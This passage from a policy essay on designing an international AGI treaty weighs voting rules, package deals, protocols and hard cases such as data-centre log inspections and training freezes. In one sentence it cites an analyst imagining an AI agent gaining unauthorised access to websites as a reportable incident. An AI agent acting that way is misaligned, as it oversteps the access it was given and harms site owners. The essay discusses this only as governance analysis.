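Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all four conditions and always give a consistent ranking. A points system breaks the third condition. Suppose each bloc gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. All three values tie on three points. If somebody then adds innovation to the ballot, the points become three, two, one and zero. Bloc 1 places innovation between safety and rights, and the other blocs place it last. Safety now gets six points, rights and fairness get five each, and innovation gets two. Safety wins although no bloc has changed its ranking of the original three values. Governments would soon learn to propose extra values for this purpose, and lists of AI principles are easy to lengthen.

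The theorem leaves room for states to agree on a treaty, since it only excludes a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings. Many combinations produce no cycle. If bloc 3 ranked rights above safety, for example, rights would beat both of the other values. Arrow's framework also uses only the order of each bloc's preferences. Negotiators can use their strength as well, since a bloc that cares intensely about one clause can give way on others. Negotiators also need only one text that enough states prefer to having no treaty, not a complete ranking of values.

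The invented blocs also omit staying ahead, the priority that matters most in practice. President Trump puts it first, and no other country can share that priority with him. A better voting rule would not remove that conflict. A voting cycle could still cause trouble later if a conference of the parties voted by majority on revisions to the treaty's limits, rights and shares.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

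People who disagree about principles can often agree on what to do. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in an article of that name. For example, people may agree on protecting endangered species although some care about the animals and others about the benefits to humans. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, arguing that people who worry mainly about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers could support the same policies without settling their dispute. They were writing about AI researchers and advocates, but diplomats have long used the same method.

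Presidents Trump and Xi reached an agreement on AI at their September summit despite having different priorities. Beforehand, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi wanted its development to be "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold further talks about risks and benefits. They did this without agreeing on a name for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

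However, disagreements about reasons return when governments have to apply the measure. The US and China have not settled which incidents they will report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count under Triolo's trigger but perhaps not under Chan's. A government that fears losing control of AI would still want to hear about it as an early warning, while one that wants only to avoid an accidental war could ignore it.

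An AGI treaty would have the same problem on a larger scale. One government might support inspections because it fears rogue AI, and another because it wants to be sure its rivals aren't pulling ahead. In the hospital dispute, the first would accept patient files with the names removed if they showed the model was safe. The second might insist on the complete files in case they concealed some other project. Judges could not rely on the treaty's purpose to settle the dispute, because the governments would have deliberately left it vague. This method therefore suits measures that inspectors can apply almost mechanically, such as a numerical limit or a reporting deadline. It works poorly with a proportionality test, because judges must start by identifying what the measure is for.

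Such an agreement can also collapse when one side's reason for joining disappears. If a government accepted a training cap only because it was behind, it might leave once it caught up.

### Trading across issues

States can also concede what matters less to them in return for what matters more. Suppose the three blocs are negotiating over a cap on AI training, a court for human rights complaints and a fund that gives poorer countries computing time. Each bloc gains ten points from the clause that serves its favourite value and loses three from each of the other two clauses.

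| Clause | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | +10 | −3 | −3 |
| Complaints court | −3 | +10 | −3 |
| Computing fund | −3 | −3 | +10 |
| All three together | +4 | +4 | +4 |

If three blocs each want a clause in an AI agreement that the other two oppose, each clause will fail in a separate vote. Adopting all three as a package can still leave every bloc better off. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade of this kind.

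A package deal can fail before anyone signs it. Blocs 1 and 2 would each get seven points instead of four if they dropped the computing fund, but bloc 3 would then lose six points by joining, so it would stay out. The other two can accept that only if the treaty works without bloc 3. A training cap would probably fail if a third of the world ignored it. This gives bloc 3 some leverage, though a bloc with few chips and no engineers would have less.

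The United States may not be willing to trade access to its most advanced AI for an agreement. After the September summit, President Trump said that the country was at least a year ahead of China in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Other countries have bargaining power too. The column in Mint suggests that middle powers such as India, Brazil and Canada jointly make access to their markets, schools, hospitals and power grids conditional on safety commitments. AI companies need customers to recover their enormous investments, so this might work if the coalition held together. But each member would be tempted to make a separate deal for early access to the best models.

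Trading also ties AI safety to unrelated disputes. The September summit covered tariffs, coal, rare earths and Iran as well as AI, and the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If an AI agreement depended on tariff concessions, a trade dispute over a product such as soybeans could end it.

The most serious harm from such trades falls on people outside the negotiations. A government might let inspectors read complete patient files in return for cheap computing time, although the patients never agreed to this and might never benefit from the computers. Negotiators can reasonably trade money, access and deadlines. They should not trade away rights for which the treaty sets a minimum standard, because that standard would then fail to protect anyone.

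### Starting with a small group

A small group of states can agree on more than all 193 UN members can, and others can join later. Several groups had formed by the end of 2026, each with its own priorities. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call want oversight of the most advanced models. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. In July China launched the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding signatories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as an initiative on infrastructure and capacity for the Global South, and notes that it includes no major Western democracy.

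One drawback is that each group can become more committed to its own order of values. The American group puts security first, the Chinese one development and the Nordic one human control. A country that joins two of them may have incompatible duties, such as keeping chips away from outsiders in one group and sharing computing power in another. This need not happen, because Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Nordic call and the American declaration and could perhaps help bring the texts closer together. Poorer countries may have fewer options. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the G7 had not consulted the Global South on its framework for "trusted partners" in AI, while China was offering training and technology.

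Small groups also leave out states that matter. President Stubb of Finland would like an inspection agency within the UN, like the one for nuclear energy, but is willing to leave open whether it belongs to the UN so that nobody rejects it for that reason alone, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report of an interview with Politico. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes that the G7 and the G20 will take up the idea. This flexibility makes sense because American and Chinese companies run over 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, according to the ITU. A cap adopted only by the call's signatories would hardly restrict the most advanced training. If the United States and China agreed on a cap by themselves, it might work for a while, but everyone else would have to live with the order of values they chose.

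Drafters can reduce the risk of moving first by delaying a treaty's obligations until enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricts, had ratified it. An AGI treaty could set its threshold as a share of the world's computing power, so that no early member would have to restrict itself while its main rivals raced ahead. But such a clause would give the largest powers a veto. If the threshold were two-thirds of the data centres in the ITU's figures, the treaty could not take effect without the United States or China.

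Founders may also weaken the text to attract one important state, as the negotiators of the Framework Convention did for the United States. They can avoid this by setting the minimum terms before inviting other states, but then they have to accept that some states will never join.

### Separate protocols

Governments could sign a short framework agreement and put each value in its own protocol, instead of ranking the values in one treaty. Camelli and de Mooij propose something similar for the UN, a framework with six annexes. One would set up common tests for the most advanced models, and another would organise access to computing power, data and skills. Others would cover matters such as AI in public administration and the compatibility of national rules. Governments that disagree on one annex could still make progress on the rest, and experts could revise the tests without reopening the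 argument about who pays for computing centres.

The history of human rights law shows what can go wrong. The UN planned one covenant on human rights, but in the early 1950s its members decided to split it in two, which let governments ratify one without the other. The United States ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China ratified only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. The two countries whose consent an AGI treaty most needs are therefore bound by different covenants.

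A set of AI protocols could divide the world in the same way. The leading AI states might join a protocol on security, while only countries with little to share join the one on sharing benefits. Safety would then rank above fairness in practice, even though nobody had chosen that order. Conflicts between protocols would also be hard to settle. If the body in charge of access promised a country a model that the body in charge of safety had refused to approve, neither could overrule the other unless the framework agreement gave one of them that authority. To write that clause, states would have to return to the argument about order that the protocols were meant to avoid.

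Drafters can make it harder for states to accept only the protocols that suit them by linking the protocols. For example, a state could receive computing time under the access protocol only if it had accepted inspections under the safety protocol, and could vote on safety limits only if it had paid its share into the access fund. But linking also makes joining harder. A sensible compromise would be to link the few protocols that depend on each other, such as those on training limits and access to models, and let governments choose among the rest.

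## Testing a draft order on hard cases

Drafters can find faults in the three model clauses by applying them to disputes before any government signs. The four cases below are invented, but the one about data-centre logs draws on chemical weapons inspections, and the one about monitoring a population draws on European court rulings. Each case assumes a treaty with only one of the clauses.

The safety clause gives priority to substantial reductions in catastrophic risk. The rights clause requires every measure to comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The floors clause combines limits on AI (Annex I) and a few absolute rights (Annex II) with a proportionality test.

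### Logs from a data centre

The electricity use of a large data centre suggests that one of its customers has trained a model above the treaty's limit. Inspectors ask for three months of logs, which would show what ran on the chips and for how long. The logs also contain private questions that people typed into a chatbot, and the training code of a company that nobody suspects. This resembles the hospital dispute, except that the inspectors now have a specific suspicion. Catastrophic safety conflicts here with privacy and trade secrets.

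Governments have already dealt with a similar problem at chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in any other member state. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out how the inspected state may manage the inspectors' access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking for listed chemicals. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has withheld is unrelated to a violation, and it may not use these protections to hide one. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive procedure they consider acceptable, and they may not keep irrelevant material.

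Logging off the computers, however, would not work for AI, because they hold the evidence. The restricted laboratory test is a better precedent. An automated reviewer could read the logs and report only whether a training run had broken the limit. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests similar screening for AI companies' code, but warns that inspectors would struggle to confirm that the reviewer had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it.

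Delay is also more dangerous with AI. A state can keep chemical inspectors off a site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. It has to record the vehicles that leave the site in the meantime, but such records wouldn't reveal that a company had deleted its logs. An AI treaty would therefore have to require companies to keep their logs from the moment an inspection is requested.

Under the safety clause, the technical body asks whether reading the logs would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. A single inspection hardly affects that risk, while a system of inspections might affect it a great deal, and the clause leaves open which the body should assess. The inspectors will nearly always lose if it assesses the single inspection and nearly always win if it assesses the system, in which case they can read everything at once, including the private questions.

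Under the **rights clause**, the inspectors have a legitimate aim but must show that reading the logs is necessary. They would have to try the automated check first and could open individual records only if it left doubt. The chatbot's users could ask the review court to suspend the inspection, and a suspension does little harm if the logs are safe. The clause helps the unsuspected company less, because the Covenant contains no right to property and the clause therefore does not protect the company's trade secrets.

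The **floors clause** leads to much the same decision. Annex I prohibits the oversized training run but does not specify how inspectors may look for it, and reading logs violates nothing in Annex II. The court therefore applies the proportionality test, which also requires the automated check first. This clause also omits trade secrets from its list of values. Drafters who choose either of these clauses should add a confidentiality annex, like the one in the chemical treaty.

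A reasonable state could accept managed access to the logs. All but four states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW background document, 2025), and the OPCW, the treaty's implementing body, had made 4,891 industry inspections by August 2025. Managed access also applies to some routine inspections under the treaty's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* (Acts Online). A state with a large AI industry would probably reject the safety clause, because its companies could lose their secrets without anyone first looking for a milder method. It might be easier to persuade if inspectors visited only the largest clusters, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends, and if companies built AI data centres away from military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests.

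The precedent has limits, though. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The procedure may have deterred cheating, but it is untested in a real dispute. Managed access also helps only at sites that inspectors know about. In May 2026, well after the fall of Syria's President Assad, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions he had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

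### Monitoring a whole population

A government hears from an ally that someone in its territory is secretly developing better training methods. The government proposes to collect everyone's electricity readings, internet records and private messages for two years and have an AI system search them. Here safety conflicts with privacy and free expression, since people who know the state reads their messages may write less freely.

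The government's worry is reasonable. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A government trying to find them all would have to search homes and small offices, and might still miss some.

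European judges have ruled on similar programmes for catching terrorists and spies. The best-known case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in May 2021. The court allowed governments to intercept messages in bulk but required "end-to-end safeguards", including approval at the outset by a body independent of the executive, an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent review afterwards.

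Britain lost even though the court considered its commissioner and tribunal effective. Nobody independent had authorised the interception, and warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms. Officials could also search for a particular person's messages without prior internal approval. *Mass surveillance* (2025), a factsheet by the court's registry and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, explains that Sweden lost on the same day over narrower faults. One was that Swedish law did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners. This fault matters for an AI treaty because governments might well pass such material to foreign inspectors.

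The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter in some respects. It allows a government to make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for national security only if the country faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. "Foreseeable" might cover a danger from AI that is not yet imminent, but a general fear of AI would presumably not be enough.

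Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021) questions whether the British case was a win for privacy, because a government could follow every procedure and still monitor everyone. According to a separate opinion in the same case, the legal nature of the safeguards is also unclear. Treaty drafters could avoid this ambiguity by making monitoring unlawful if any one safeguard is missing.

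Under the **safety clause**, the technical body would approve the programme if it expected a substantial reduction in risk. Nobody would have to look for a milder method or set an end date. The clause overrides only the treaty's own protections, so a European government would probably still lose in the human rights court. A government not subject to such a court could go ahead.

The body would have one reason to refuse. A system that reads everyone's messages could help a dictator permanently take away people's ability to govern themselves, which falls under the clause's definition of catastrophe. The Council of Europe notes that the human rights court has made a similar point about terrorism, warning against replacing the terrorist threat with unfettered executive power over private lives.

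Under the **rights clause**, the proposal has a legitimate aim but fails the test of necessity. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so the government could start by interviewing these researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. The American financial regulator, for example, offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking suppliers' records and infrared images of suspect buildings. If these methods pointed to a particular company or district, the government could propose a narrower, temporary programme, which might pass.

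The **floors clause** also leads to a refusal, because privacy comes under the proportionality test. However, the clause forbids a state to "permit" training above the limit, so a government that fears blame for a run it didn't know about has a reason to watch everybody. Drafters should specify that a state complies if it takes reasonable steps to find and stop such runs. They could also amend Annex II to forbid permanent monitoring of everyone's private messages.

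A reasonable state could accept the refusal of mass monitoring, although its neighbours would bear some of the risk. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, and targeted methods will miss some of them. Mass monitoring might miss them too, so refusing it still seems right. That could change as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few people who might reveal it.

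### A freeze on large training runs

In one hypothetical case, the conference of the parties freezes all training above 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. An institute in a country with no advanced AI wants to train a model to find tuberculosis drugs. It needs 4 × 10^24 operations, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The United States and China keep the general-purpose models they trained before the freeze, and their laboratories use them to design drugs. The freeze protects safety, but it harms patients who are waiting for a treatment and is unfair to states without advanced AI.

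Under the safety clause, the freeze stands for as long as it substantially reduces the risk. When the institute asks for an exemption, it is again unclear what the technical body should assess. Stopping one medical model would hardly reduce the risk, so the body could allow it, but the next hundred applicants could make the same argument. The body does not have to consider which countries are ahead or when the freeze should end.

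The rights clause gives the institute little help, so the freeze would probably stand. The Covenant protects life, but a court might not treat a delay in research as a limit on that right. The rights to health and to the benefits of science are in the other covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, which drafters could add to the clause. Neither covenant gives one country a right to catch up with another.

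Under the **floors clause**, the run breaks the limit in Annex I, so the institute loses unless the annex contains an exception. The institute could challenge the limit itself as a disproportionate setback to fairness between states. But the clause applies the proportionality test only "within those bounds", and the limit is one of the bounds. The two leading countries would argue that the court has no power to review the limit. Drafters should require the conference to justify each limit it sets, and let the court check the reasons without choosing a new number.

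With that change, the court would probably uphold the freeze but could ask the conference to consider an exception for medicine. To recognise a suitable model, inspectors might use two conditions that Scher considers for preventing AI that can automate AI research. Code could make up no more than 5 percent of the model's training data, and the model would have to score low on tests of AI research. The tuberculosis model could probably meet both conditions, but this would not prove it safe, since nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. A model that designs drugs might also design poisons, so the institute's model would also need to pass separate tests for that danger.

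The institute's country would have little reason to accept the safety clause or the rights clause as they stand. It could reasonably accept the floors clause if the limit had a review date, the medical exception had a deadline for decisions, and the leading countries shared access to their existing models in the meantime. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project to develop AI as one condition for ending a halt. This project would make the freeze easier to accept if other countries had a real share in it. The United States and China might object to sharing, but without it they would be asking other countries to agree to a permanent American and Chinese lead.

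### Closing a service that critics use

A month before an election, a government shuts down an AI service that opposition journalists use to search leaked documents. The government claims that the service could help terrorists make a virus, but other services built on the same model stay open. The government appeals to safety, while the journalists appeal to free expression and voters' right to be informed.

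Governments have attached weak safeguards to worthy aims before. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungarian amendments that had the stated aim of protecting children and also restricted content about homosexuality and gender reassignment. One provision gave certain adults access to the criminal records of people who had committed sexual offences against children. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 153* (2026), the court objected that the person who asked for a record also judged whether access was necessary and proportionate. Likewise, a government that wants to close a service should not decide whether closing it is necessary.

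Bulgaria let its security agency place agents in companies and campaign groups for national security reasons, with no time limit. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the law in February 2026, as Fakti.bg reports in *Съдът в Страсбург осъди България заради закон, допускащ внедряване на тайните служби* (roughly "Strasbourg court rules against Bulgaria over a law allowing secret services to infiltrate"). The environmental group that complained did not have to prove that it was at risk of infiltration. An AGI treaty should likewise not require such proof from people who cannot know whether a secret measure affects them.

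Under the **safety clause**, the technical body decides whether the closure qualifies, which provides some protection. The government should lose, because the same model remains available elsewhere and closing one service would not substantially reduce the risk. It would have a better chance if it claimed instead that the service spreads so much propaganda that people are losing the ability to govern themselves, which also counts as a catastrophe under the clause. If the service really were dangerous, the body could approve the closure even if the government had chosen its target for political reasons.

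Under the **rights clause**, the government has to show that the closure is necessary and proportionate. It could have told the service to block dangerous biology questions instead, and its tolerance of the rival services suggests that it doesn't believe its own argument. The journalists would probably win, and the review court could suspend the closure before the election.

Under the **floors clause**, the court first checks whether the model exceeds a limit in Annex I. If it does, the government must close every service built on the model, including those its own supporters use. If it doesn't, the closure fails the proportionality test. This is probably the best of the three results, because a government cannot easily use a published technical limit to target its critics.

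Any government that expects to be in opposition one day could accept independent review of such closures, but one that never intends to leave office would probably refuse the review or ignore the ruling.

| Case | Safety clause | Rights clause | Floors clause | Could a reasonable state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre logs | All or nothing, depending on what the body assesses | Automated check first; no protection for trade secrets | Same as the rights clause | Yes, with managed access and a confidentiality annex |
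| Monitoring a population | Allowed if it substantially reduces risk | Refused; a targeted version might pass | Refused, but the duty to prevent training encourages monitoring | Yes to the refusal, at some cost in safety |
| Freeze on training | Freeze stands; exemptions at the body's discretion | Freeze probably stands | Run refused unless Annex I has an exception | Only with a medical exception, shared access and a review date |
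| Critics' AI service | Closure should fail, but the definition invites abuse | Closure fails | Closure fails unless the model exceeds a limit for everyone | Yes, if it accepts independent review |

### Signs that an order is failing

Some failures appear only after a treaty takes effect. One sign of failure is that parties describe every dispute as one about the top value. A government might invoke the safety clause in a trade dispute over chips by calling it a matter of human survival, or a company might use the rights clause to call any refusal of a licence an attack on free expression.

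Tighter definitions would help. Anyone who invokes catastrophic safety should have to describe how the particular AI system could cause the catastrophe. The treaty could also approve a system of inspections but require inspectors to justify each one. The technical body would then no longer have to choose between assessing one inspection and assessing them all.

Another sign is that **lower values never change a decision**. The factsheet on mass surveillance describes a Slovenian case in which telephone companies had to keep everyone's traffic and location data for fourteen months. Škoberne complained about this retention, but the national courts looked almost entirely at whether the police had good grounds to access his data, which he had not disputed. They hardly addressed his main complaint, on which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2024.

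A treaty body should therefore explain how each decision compromised each value and which milder measures it considered. Outsiders could then count how often each value changed a decision. If privacy had changed none of fifty decisions, safety would strictly outrank it in practice, whatever the treaty's wording.

Written reasons can become routine, so someone independent has to review them. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a public prosecutor's office is not independent enough to approve access to retained data. It later found that even a judge's approval was not enough when the judge had heard only from the investigators. A review court could appoint an advocate for people who do not know that inspectors want their data.

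**Exceptions can also grow** until they replace the rule, even if there may be a good reason for each extension. Scher and colleagues expect that their limits on research may eventually have to cover ways of building AI besides machine learning. Exemptions from a freeze could grow too, if every company claimed a medical use for its next model.

The usual remedy is an expiry date, which should apply to the power itself. In Slovenia, the fourteen-month limit applied to the storage of each record, and the court held that this did not make up for the lack of limits on the scheme as a whole. Renewal should require fresh evidence and a new vote, because a temporary exception could otherwise continue for decades.

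The last sign is that **nobody can rule in time**. The complaints in the British surveillance case dated from 2013 to 2015, according to the American Society of International Law, and the final judgment came in 2021. An AI model would probably be obsolete by the end of a dispute that long.

Deadlines alone will not solve this. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors give as little as 12 hours' notice of the site they want to see. But by May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and only 144 had issued or promised the required two-year visas or did not require visas, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In October 2026 the OPCW's new head warned that it might have to cut core activities because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time. An AGI treaty could require a state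 to provide visas and pay its first years' contributions before it gains a vote. It could also let the review court issue temporary orders within days.

Drafters should also specify what happens if a deadline passes without a ruling. In the four cases, a sensible default would preserve the logs unread, leave the population unmonitored, delay the tuberculosis model and let the critics' service reopen. Patients could die because of the delay, so the tuberculosis case should have the shortest deadline.
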